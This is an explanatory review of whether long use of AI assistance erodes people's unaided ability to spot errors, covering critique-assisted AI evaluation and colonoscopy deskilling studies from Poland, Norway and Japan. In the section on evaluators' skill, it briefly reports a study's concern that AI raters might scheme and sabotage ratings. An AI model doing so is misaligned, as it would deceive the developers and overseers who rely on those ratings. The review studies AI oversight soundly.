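# Loss of unaided error-detection skill after prolonged use of AI assistance

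## What unaided error-detection skill is and why AI oversight may need it

Error-detection skill is the ability to find faults that nobody has pointed out, such as a polyp on a colonoscopy image, a bug in a program or a false claim in a summary. Unaided performance is how well a person does this without AI assistance. AI tools now do part of the searching in clinics and offices. They also do so inside AI companies, where some help people check the output of other AI systems. People who work with such a tool for a long time may get worse at finding faults without it.

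An evaluator, a person who judges AI outputs for training or safety checks, may spend a year working with a critique model, a second AI that lists possible errors in each answer. If the critique model is then switched off, will the evaluator still catch the errors that he or she would have caught a year earlier? It could go either way, because a year of judging answers is also practice. Researchers have studied versions of this question in endoscopists, airline pilots and accountants, and in volunteers in short experiments. No one seems to have measured this directly yet in evaluators who work with critique models.

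### How critique-assisted evaluation works

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer then trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Training can therefore reward errors that the raters overlook. Raters overlook more errors as tasks get harder. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge alone.

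Critique is among the simplest of these methods. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) breaks it into small tasks. A model answers a question. A critique model reads the question and the answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. A person reads all of this and judges the answer. The judgement can then be used to train the model or to decide whether the answer goes any further. The method assumes that flaws are easier to verify than to find, which the paper illustrates with bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on code written by ChatGPT. Reviewers started with the critique model's comments already filled in, and they kept or deleted these more often than they added their own.

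Critique is also part of a longer plan. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, in which a user trains a series of increasingly strong agents. The user trains agent 1 on a task simple enough to judge alone. Agent 1 then helps the user judge agent 2 on a harder task, and each new agent helps evaluate the next. In one of their examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so the user judges the novel with help from agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The method scales only if each helper's task is simpler than the task it helps evaluate. At every step the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and depends more on the helpers. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes grow or shrink in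 the training of the next. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of this procedure and did not know when a further step would be appropriate.

Some recent designs leave people less to do even at the first step. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which critic models challenge other models' answers to mathematical questions. Each objection must include a witness, which is evidence, such as a counterexample, that a judge can check without following the whole answer. A panel of models votes on the objection, and a person decides only when the panel disagrees. An unrefuted answer counts as correct, although Marro and colleagues are clear that it has only survived scrutiny.

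### What the evaluator's own skill is for

Existing critique models miss errors or invent them, so evaluators still need to check the work themselves. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for open mathematical problems, in which critic agents vet draft proofs. The critic helped to keep wrong solutions out on almost all the problems, but on one it passed a solution that human referees later rejected because the argument relied on a technical assertion that the cited references did not prove. The referees had to notice this with no flag to guide them, which is error-detection skill in the strict sense.

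The critic also made the opposite error on another problem, rejecting at every stage a solution that the referees judged correct up to minor revisions. So the evaluator has to check the critique model as well as the answer. Weighing a stated objection takes knowledge of the subject, but it differs from searching an unmarked answer for errors, and a person could plausibly stay good at weighing objections while getting worse at searching. Critique-assisted work gives daily practice in weighing objections but may give much less in searching.

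Unaided skill also matters when the tool is unavailable. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, modelled an organisation that relies on an automated checker and decides how much human practice to pay for. A better checker makes extra human skill worth less while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their simulation, the organisation with the best checker keeps no routine practice. It catches 99.3% of errors in normal operation but 21.5% at the moment the checker fails. The organisation with the weakest checker catches 86.8% in normal operation and 75.0% at the moment of failure. These figures depend on assumed parameters and are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more robust, though it may not hold where a tool makes expert skill more valuable instead of replacing it.

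An outage is the mild case because everyone expects the tool to work again. Evaluators might also have to drop a critique model because they no longer trust it. The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping people in evaluation partly because AI raters might become able to scheme and sabotage the ratings. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as a dependency trap, in which people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need human judgement to be confident that the AI remains reliable there.

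Poor judgement by evaluators could also affect the AI systems they oversee. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. A tired or detached overseer approves fluent explanations quickly. If developers treat those approvals as success and train on them, the system can drift towards confident output that is easy to skim, which weakens scrutiny further. This is a position paper, and they propose the loop as a possibility but do not measure it.

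Oversight may not have to rest on unaided people. Gan and Gan themselves note that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second reliable checker, or can safely delay the decision or suspend the service. People's contribution may also be shrinking. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation past one turn were less likely to be right. Part of the gain may have come from people answering what they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest, an advantage that shrinks as models answer more questions correctly.

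Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, well ahead of unaided raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right on 60.5%, while the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Stronger models may leave fewer cases where people do better, or different ones. As long as such cases exist, whoever handles them needs to be good at finding errors the AI misses.

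### Deskilling, unformed skill and overreliance

Deskilling is the decline of a skill a person already had, through lack of practice or changed work habits. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the best-known possible example, a study in four Polish centres in which experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in fewer of their unaided colonoscopies after the centres introduced an AI detection aid.

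An unformed skill is one that a learner never acquires because the AI did the work that would have taught it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls this never-skilling and mentions a second-year resident doctor who had an AI-generated note that was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked directly. If the resident never acquired the ability, a test that looks for a decline will find none. One would have to compare the resident with doctors who trained without the AI.

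Overreliance occurs when someone using AI accepts output they should have rejected. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI on. The study was small and its test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary screening.

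Those two figures also show why poor results with the AI on are not evidence of deskilling. The same ten people produced both, and they could find most of these cancers when they read alone, so a lost ability cannot account for the 39%. Something about reading with the AI changed how they searched, perhaps the absence of a mark where they had come to expect one. Good results with the AI on do not show that skill has been kept, either, because an evaluator whose own skill has declined may score very well for as long as the critique model is good. Gan and Gan point out that a single score taken with assistance present cannot separate help with today's task from what the person is learning or failing to learn. They also distinguish deference and lost competence from the position of an expert who has not been following the current situation, and who may struggle on taking over despite still having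 the skill.

Measuring overreliance requires an unaided baseline. Jain and colleagues count overreliance only where raters with the AI do worse than raters without it on items the AI gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses a looser sign, which is that assistance helps more when the AI is right than when it is wrong. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, not a statistically significant gain, on questions it had got wrong. Because accuracy did not fall on the questions the AI got wrong, this is weak evidence of overreliance by the stricter standard.

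### What a convincing test needs

To show deskilling, a researcher has to measure people's unaided performance before they start using the AI and again after they have used it for some time. A later score alone is hard to interpret, since people who do badly may have done just as badly before they used the AI.

Even comparing scores from before and after AI use can mislead, because people's skill also changes for other reasons. In the fact-checking experiments of Jain and colleagues, unaided raters from one pool were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in a later wave, when the pool had more practice. If using an assistant had lowered such raters' accuracy by three percentage points over the same period, a before-and-after comparison would still have shown an improvement.

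The remedy is a comparison group that works through the same period without the AI. The estimate is then a difference between two changes:

effect of exposure = (after − before, with AI exposure) − (after − before, without it)

In an invented example, evaluators with a critique model find 70% of planted errors unaided at the start of the year and 68% at the end, while evaluators without one improve from 70% to 76%. The estimated effect of the model is a loss of eight points. On the simplest reading, two of those points are deskilling, a fall below what people could already do, and the other six are learning that didn't happen.

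The groups also have to be alike at the outset, and random assignment is the surest way to achieve that. Gan and Gan propose giving every team a checking tool, but in a random order, so that the teams still waiting serve as the comparison. They would measure expertise before the rollout, record how much practice and training people get during it, and take the tool away for controlled assessments. No such trial has yet settled the question for any group of evaluators.

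Comparable tasks matter as much as comparable people. In the Google DeepMind data, the majority vote of unaided raters was right on 80.6% of all the sentences and on 71.3% of the 280 that the AI found hardest to judge. If a company let its AI settle the easy items and then tested its raters only on the rest, it would see a drop of about nine points even if nobody's skill had changed. Gan and Gan therefore ask for new cases with independently established answers, and for planted errors where natural ones are too rare. They would also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise seem to detect errors perfectly.

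Finally, test results can depend on whether the AI is coming back. Researchers can test people who still use the AI by measuring their performance on AI-free days, as in the Polish study. That performance reflects both their ability and their habits from assisted days. Someone used to waiting for a marker, for example, may search less hard. AI-free days also provide a little practice, which could slow any decline. Once the AI has been permanently removed, people know that no marker will come and start practising again at once, so their results can depend on when they are tested. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, the gap in detection between the organisations with the best and the weakest checker is about 53 points when the checker fails and about 6 points ten periods later.

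For AI oversight, an AI-free day is like a short outage of the critique model, and permanent removal is like a decision to stop trusting it. A study of removal would need to test evaluators on the first day and again some weeks later. A low score that recovers within days could reflect rusty habits as easily as lost knowledge. A score that stays low despite effort and renewed practice would be much stronger evidence of a real loss of skill.

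## The Polish colonoscopy study that found a decline

Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of work that routinely produce a record of how well people find things nobody has pointed out. An endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, looks for polyps (small growths on the bowel wall), and removes any that could turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp. A higher ADR is associated with better protection against bowel cancer, so it is a standard measure of an endoscopist's work. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks suspected polyps on the live image, in this study with a green box.

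Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported the fall in unaided ADR at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, August 2025). Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) cites the study as evidence that AI tools can quickly wear down human abilities, although Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, says in the same article that more studies need to confirm the effect. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but his caution is well founded because the study's design leaves open whether the endoscopists or their patients changed.

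### How the study worked

The four Polish centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of CADe in bowel cancer screening. Each installed the same Olympus system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the AI processor turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the day of the examination determined whether a patient got AI assistance. This applied to diagnostic patients as well as people who came for screening.

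Budzyń and colleagues reviewed the records of the diagnostic patients from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022, roughly three months on either side of the installation. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. They also excluded endoscopists who had not worked in both periods, and patients with known lesions, inflammatory bowel disease or an earlier bowel resection. That left 795 colonoscopies from before the installation and 1,382 from after it (648 without AI and 734 with it).

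Nineteen endoscopists (sixteen physicians and three surgeons) performed the colonoscopies. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. A real loss of ability among them would therefore be deskilling rather than a failure to develop the skill in the first place.

Allocation by date allows a fairly good comparison between AI days and AI-free days after the installation, because both took place at the same centres in the same months. But the study's main result compares AI-free days after the installation with all days before it, and that comparison was not randomised. Anything else that changed between the autumn and the following winter could have affected the result, and the study had no group of endoscopists who worked through the same months without any exposure to AI. It therefore supplies only the change in the exposed group, which is half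 of the calculation set out in the previous section. If ADR at Polish centres without AI also fell by six points that winter, the estimated effect of exposure would be zero.

Even the allocation by date is not entirely clear. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical summary for gastroenterologists, points out that the paper does not establish whether every unaided patient from the second period was randomly assigned to the AI-free group.

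### What happened to detection

Before the AI was installed, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, and chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large.

Budzyń and colleagues then used logistic regression to adjust for differences in patients' sex, age band and reason for referral. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure were 0.69 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The unadjusted ratio was 0.70, so these differences explain almost none of the fall.

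Detection of the more dangerous growths did not decline. The average number of advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, was 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. The endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, finds the cancer figures somewhat reassuring, since cancers and large polyps are much easier to see than small ones. A less attentive endoscopist might well miss the small ones first. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If the average had fallen by a fifth, as ADR did, the drop would have been about 0.013, well within the study's margin of error of 0.03.

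ADR also leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which can lead to cancer too and take more effort to spot. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply to letters about the study that any deskilling might look worse with these lesions included, but nobody has tested that.

With the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 colonoscopies, or 25.3%. That was about three percentage points higher than on AI-free days in the same period, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.5 points lower to 7.5 points higher. It was also about three points lower than the same endoscopists' rate a few months earlier, when they had no AI at all. Chance could explain either difference.

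### Why a lower detection rate need not mean lower skill

ADR depends on the patients as well as the endoscopist. Leaving aside the occasional patient without adenomas who is wrongly recorded as having one, it is roughly the product of two quantities:

ADR ≈ prevalence × sensitivity

Prevalence is the share of patients who have at least one adenoma, and sensitivity is the share of those patients in whom the endoscopist finds one. The study measured only the product of the two, which is the share of all patients in whom the endoscopist found an adenoma. Johan Hulleman, a Manchester researcher who has studied reliance on AI in mammography, makes this objection in Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025), saying that nobody knows how many polyps the patients really had.

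Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of patients had an adenoma throughout. An ADR of 28.4% would then mean that the endoscopists found adenomas in 71% of the patients who had them, and an ADR of 22.4% would mean that they found them in 56%, which would be a serious decline. But the ADR would fall by the same amount if the endoscopists stayed at 71% and the share of patients with an adenoma dropped from 40% to about 32%. The fall would then come entirely from a change in which patients were examined.

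Prevalence and sensitivity could also both have fallen. If prevalence fell to 36%, for example, sensitivity would have to fall to 62% to produce the observed figure.

The AI days help a little in choosing between these accounts, because they drew on the same period as the AI-free days.

| | Before, no AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Sensitivity if prevalence stayed at 40% | 71% | 56% | 63% |
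| Sensitivity if prevalence fell from 40% to about 32% | 71% | 71% | 80% |

If prevalence did not change, endoscopists working with the AI did worse than they had done alone a few months before. This could happen if they searched less carefully on every day of the second period and the AI made up only part of the loss. If prevalence fell, the endoscopists kept their skill and the AI improved detection by about 13%, which is nearer to the relative gain of about 20% in an earlier randomised trial of the same device. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions but is far from proven, because the AI may have been of little use at first. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, says in Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy* that the system initially flagged many harmless features and did not immediately improve detection.

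If endoscopists had become worse at spotting each adenoma, they should also have found somewhat fewer per patient among the patients in whom they found any. That average hardly changed, going from 1.91 to 1.92. This fits a change in patients slightly better than a change in endoscopists, but the margin of error was about a third of an adenoma in either direction, which is large enough to hide the expected drop.

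### Changes in patients and workload

The patients may have changed because Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme for most of 2022, starting on 1 January, a few weeks after the AI arrived. The suspension freed capacity at all four centres, which used it to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and most of the second period came after the suspension began. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their limitations as a potential confounder.

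In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raises a different concern about the numbers. He suggests that a near doubling of the workload could have left the endoscopists tired or short of time. He adds that new technology tends to bring other changes in how a clinic works, none of which the study measured.

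Fatigue is plausible, but the rise in diagnostic colonoscopies probably overstates the rise in work. The extra patients took slots that screening patients would have filled, and the 795 does not include screening examinations. The earlier counts are also strangely even across the four centres, at 197, 198, 199 and 201. If something other than demand held each centre to about 200, the two totals are weak evidence of workload. The best evidence would have been withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, because a rushed endoscopist would have shorter times. The study had no data on it, which Zhou considers an important omission because withdrawal time can affect ADR considerably.

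The waiting-list patients are harder to rule out as an explanation, because people who had been waiting for a non-urgent examination could easily have had fewer adenomas than the patients the centres saw in the autumn. Between the two groups, the median age fell from 62 to 59, the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, and the share of patients under sedation rose from 77.1% to 81.9%.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that having more men and more sedation should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall more striking. They are right about men, who had more adenomas in this study, as in others. Their argument about sedation is weaker because their own analysis found no clear relation between sedation and detection.

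Age, which Hulleman suggested might explain the result, probably accounts for little of it on its own. Across the whole study, the endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower ADR by six points, the share of patients under 60 would have had to rise by about 29 percentage points. The median age fell by three years, which suggests a much smaller shift. The regression adjusted for age in the same two bands, so age differences within a band could still matter, but only if they were large.

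The regression could only partly adjust for the reason each patient needed a colonoscopy. The records gave no reason for 35.1% of patients before AI was introduced and 39.8% after, and the model separated only patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, from everyone else. The paper describes the reasons for referral as broadly similar in the two periods, although the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

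The adenoma detection rate fell in every referral category, including patients with no recorded reason, so a simple shift of patients between categories cannot account for the result, but a change within the categories could. For example, patients referred for a change in bowel habit in February may have been less likely to have adenomas than those referred for the same complaint in October, and adjusting for sex and age band would not reveal this. Zhou similarly thinks that some confounding probably remains after the adjustments.

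### Differences between centres and endoscopists

Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

| Centre | Unaided ADR before | Unaided ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

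The headline figure depends a good deal on Centre 3. At the other three centres, ADR fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 9.5 points to a rise of about half a point, so the decline there was not statistically significant.

The ADR fell most at the two centres where it started highest. Siddique reads this as a sign that the best performers have the most to lose, which especially worries her because they also gain the least from AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that centres with a low ADR had less room to fall. They also mention regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high ADR over three months has probably had some luck, and its next ADR will tend to be lower even if nothing about the centre has changed. With about 200 colonoscopies, luck alone could easily move an ADR near 40% by five percentage points or more.

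Regression to the mean may well explain why Centre 3 fell so much further than Centre 2, but it explains the overall decline less easily. If luck were the only cause, the two centres that started low should have tended to rise, and neither did. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers picked these centres because their autumn results were high. Luck could still have raised the combined autumn figure, but the confidence interval for the overall change already allows for ordinary sampling error.

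The decline was also uneven among the endoscopists. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The women did only about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for nearly two thirds of the overall decline, so the result depends heavily on a few individuals. It would be unwise to build a theory on this difference between the women and the men, because five people is a very small group, the women started with a high rate, and their centres may have differed from those where most of the men worked.

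Only four endoscopists had a higher ADR after exposure than before. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall was consistent across several centres and most endoscopists, which pointed to a real change in behaviour. In the same article, Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, said his own ADR might vary by eight points or more by chance in a sample that small. He called the finding "certainly a signal" but thought it was hard to draw real conclusions from it.

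Bhuta's estimate is, if anything, modest. The average endoscopist in the study did about 42 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 34 after, which gives a standard error of about ten percentage points for the change in one person's ADR, so individual results are nearly meaningless. The overall pattern gives some information. If everyone's expected ADR had fallen by six points, about a quarter of the endoscopists would still have appeared to improve by chance, which is close to what happened. But the screening suspension also affected every centre, and a shared change in patients would produce the same pattern as a shared change in endoscopists' behaviour.

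### Three months and about forty assisted colonoscopies

Osmani and Hulleman both doubt that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The endoscopists' limited use of the AI strengthens that doubt. The study's 734 assisted colonoscopies come to about 39 per endoscopist, though the true number was somewhat higher because this count leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre and any screening patients. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies without AI and continued to do unaided ones every week, so it is hard to see how they could have forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

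Budzyń and colleagues themselves rely on a similar argument. They acknowledge that endoscopists' skills might have drifted over time for reasons unrelated to AI, but answer that the study was short and that the skills of such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months. If that is right, it also counts against a rapid loss of skill through AI.

A quick change in behaviour is much easier to believe. Osmani suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits in ways that hurt their performance when the AI was off. Romańczyk's explanation to Michigan Public was that endoscopists subconsciously wait for the green box and pay less attention. The paper suggests that people who rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused without them, and cites an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used CADe. In a letter with the same title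 as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the endoscopists may have shifted their attention to other parts of the task.

None of these explanations involves lost knowledge. The result would be just as serious for a patient examined on a day without AI, but the remedy might be very different, because someone who has stopped searching carefully may recover as soon as they notice.

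Such habits were especially likely to appear in this study because the endoscopists kept using AI between their AI-free days. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that the effect may fade once exposure stops.

Romańczyk and his colleagues could not find out whether it did. He told Science in Poland that the mix of patients referred to the centres had changed, which prevented further follow-up. He also said the team did not know whether endoscopists saw less without the AI or performed the examination differently. The later change in referrals makes it harder to accept the assumption that the patient population was steady during the study itself.

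### Could exposed control groups make AI look better than it is?

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that randomised trials of CADe, including those outside Poland, could overstate its benefit. In a typical trial, the same endoscopists do some colonoscopies with the AI and some without, and researchers take the difference as the benefit of the AI. If using the AI makes endoscopists worse at unaided colonoscopy, the control group no longer represents ordinary care, and part of the apparent benefit comes from worse performance in that group.

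In the Polish study, the detection rate was 25.3% with the AI and 22.4% on AI-free days in the same period, so the AI seems to add about three points. But the rate with the AI was still about three points lower than in the months before anyone used it. A trial that began on the day of installation would measure only the gain.

Randomised trials may have considerably overstated the benefit of CADe. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 such trials in which ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it, a gain of eight points. If exposure to AI had lowered the control groups' rates by six points, as in the main Polish result, the real gain over ordinary care would be only two points. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori note that many observational studies have found no benefit from CADe, as would be expected if the trials overstated it.

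That is an interesting possibility but a weak inference. The comparison with the earlier months assumes, like the rest of the study, that the patients in the two periods were alike. If prevalence fell, the AI-free days give the right baseline and the gain of three points is real. Observational studies might also find no benefit for other reasons, such as endoscopists in everyday practice ignoring the markers or switching the system off. Zhou objects that one would have to check whether the control-group endoscopists in each trial had used CADe at all. This bias could not arise where one set of endoscopists used the AI and another never did.

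Researchers could test this claim by comparing each control group's detection rate with the same endoscopists' rate before the trial, or by checking whether the apparent benefit of CADe is smaller in trials whose control endoscopists had not been exposed to AI. A smaller benefit in those trials would be better evidence for the hypothesis than anything in the Polish data.

Mori and his colleagues have mostly been cautious about claiming that AI exposure caused the decline. They open the paper's discussion by stating that exposure reduced detection, but they conclude only that it *might* do so and call for randomised crossover trials, in which endoscopists would work with and without AI in a random order. In their reply, they describe the study as a source of hypotheses and say that better trials should establish whether the effect is real. Sánchez also treats findings from a single before-and-after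 comparison as sources of hypotheses. Larger colonoscopy studies from Norway and Japan have since tested for a decline in unaided detection and found none.

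## Colonoscopy studies in Japan and Norway that found no decline

Two other studies looked for a fall in unaided detection among endoscopists who had used CADe, and neither found one. A Norwegian trial tested endoscopists after they had stopped using the software altogether. In Japan, researchers followed one hospital for three years while its endoscopists used CADe in only some examinations. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies and the Polish one, so the conflicting results don't come from rival groups. The three studies differ in when they tested endoscopists and what they counted, which may explain much of the disagreement.

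### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen and colleagues analysed 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists performed at three Norwegian outpatient clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each endoscopist worked without CADe, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were classed as experienced because they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

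The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national endoscopy registry uses this figure as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate (ADR) because it does not depend on a laboratory report. It includes serrated lesions, which ADR leaves out, but excludes polyps under 5 mm. The endoscopist must estimate each polyp's size by comparing it with the forceps or snare.

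| | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The experienced endoscopists' rate hardly changed. Three of the six found polyps less often at the end than at the start, and three found them more often, as one would expect from chance alone. The software clearly helped the inexperienced group, whose rate rose by almost eight points while they had it.

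After the software was removed, that group also appeared to keep about half of its gain, mostly because the share of colonoscopies done by each member had changed. Three of the seven did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, and all three had started with rates below the group's average. If each of the seven had kept the same rate as at the start, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%, because those with higher starting rates were now doing most of the colonoscopies. The odds ratio, which accounts for who did each colonoscopy, is therefore close to 1. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit to last after removal, but it did not.

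The odds ratios are not adjusted for changes in the patients. Pedersen and colleagues included a factor in their adjusted analysis only if a simpler analysis had suggested that it mattered, and the difference between the first and last phases did not meet that criterion. The lack of adjustment matters little for the experienced endoscopists. Slightly fewer of their later patients came for surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, a group in which endoscopists find many polyps. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the shift in reasons for referral could account for about half of the one-point fall.

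The change in patient mix matters more for the inexperienced group. Between the first phase and the last, the share of their patients with inflammatory bowel disease, who have few polyps, fell from 25.8% to 15.1%, while the share who came for surveillance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Those changes alone would have raised the detection rate by nearly three percentage points. They probably result in part from the same change in who was doing the work, since endoscopists at different clinics see different patients. Still, they could be masking a small loss of skill.

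### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital put CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of endoscopists at 53.

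Patients were not strictly randomized to rooms, so the researchers paired each patient from a CADe room with one from an ordinary room who was similar in age, sex, reason for referral and quality of bowel preparation. This left 4,712 patients, 2,356 in each group, out of almost 19,000 who had a colonoscopy in those years. The researchers excluded most of the others before matching, for instance because they had known polyps or because a novice had examined them.

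In a conference abstract on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported an ADR of 40.5% with CADe and 32.4% without it. The eight-point gap measures how much the software helped. The team used cumulative summation (CUSUM), a running score, to see whether unaided detection was changing over time.

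Suppose, for example, that a hospital expects endoscopists to find an adenoma in 30% of colonoscopies. The score rises by 0.3 for each colonoscopy in which no adenoma is found and falls by 0.7 for each one in which an adenoma is found, so an endoscopist with a 30% detection rate ends at zero. After 100 colonoscopies, a detection rate of 36% gives a score of −6, and a rate of 24% gives +6. On a graph of the score, the slope changes when the endoscopist's detection rate changes.

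The analyst then draws two limits. A score below the lower limit is good evidence that the endoscopist meets the acceptable standard, and a score above the upper limit is good evidence of unacceptable performance. A score between the limits is not yet conclusive.

Misawa and colleagues calculated the score from unaided colonoscopies and tested it in blocks of 50. They grouped the endoscopists by their ADR before CADe was introduced. The scores of the high detectors, whose ADR had been 25% or more, ended up below the lower limit, which the team interpreted as faster learning. The low detectors' scores stayed between the limits. Okumura and colleagues concluded that unaided detection did not decline over time.

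This is good evidence against a steep or steadily worsening loss, but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because the score compares endoscopists with a fixed standard and not with their own past performance. If the standard were 25%, an endoscopist whose detection rate dropped from 40% to 34% would still have a falling score, but it would fall more gently. A drop soon after the software was introduced, like the one in Poland, might also look like a somewhat lower starting level followed by years of stability. For the low detectors, a score that stays between the limits is inconclusive about whether they lost any skill.

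*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. The editorial also notes that the study took place at one hospital, did not include beginners and had developers of the CADe system on the research team. These limitations are reasons to replicate the result elsewhere before calling it robust.

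### The dispute over cancers in the Japanese data

Henry and East (2026) pointed to a pattern in the study's supplementary data in their letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Endoscopists had found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and above, more high-grade adenomas and more invasive cancers in the rooms without CADe. The rate of invasive cancer there was more than double the rate in the rooms with CADe. Henry and East suggested that CADe draws endoscopists' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. They argued that ADR probably predicts cancer because a high ADR is a sign of careful inspection, so software that adds tiny adenomas to the count could raise ADR without making anyone more careful.

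In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues accepted that the proportion of high-grade adenomas was 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it, and that of invasive cancers 1.8% and 0.7%. But they noted that the numbers were small and that the share of patients with an advanced growth did not differ significantly (4.7% without CADe, 4.1% with it). The cancers also measured 20.6 mm on average, and lesions of that size are hard to overlook with or without CADe. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in a way the matching had not captured.

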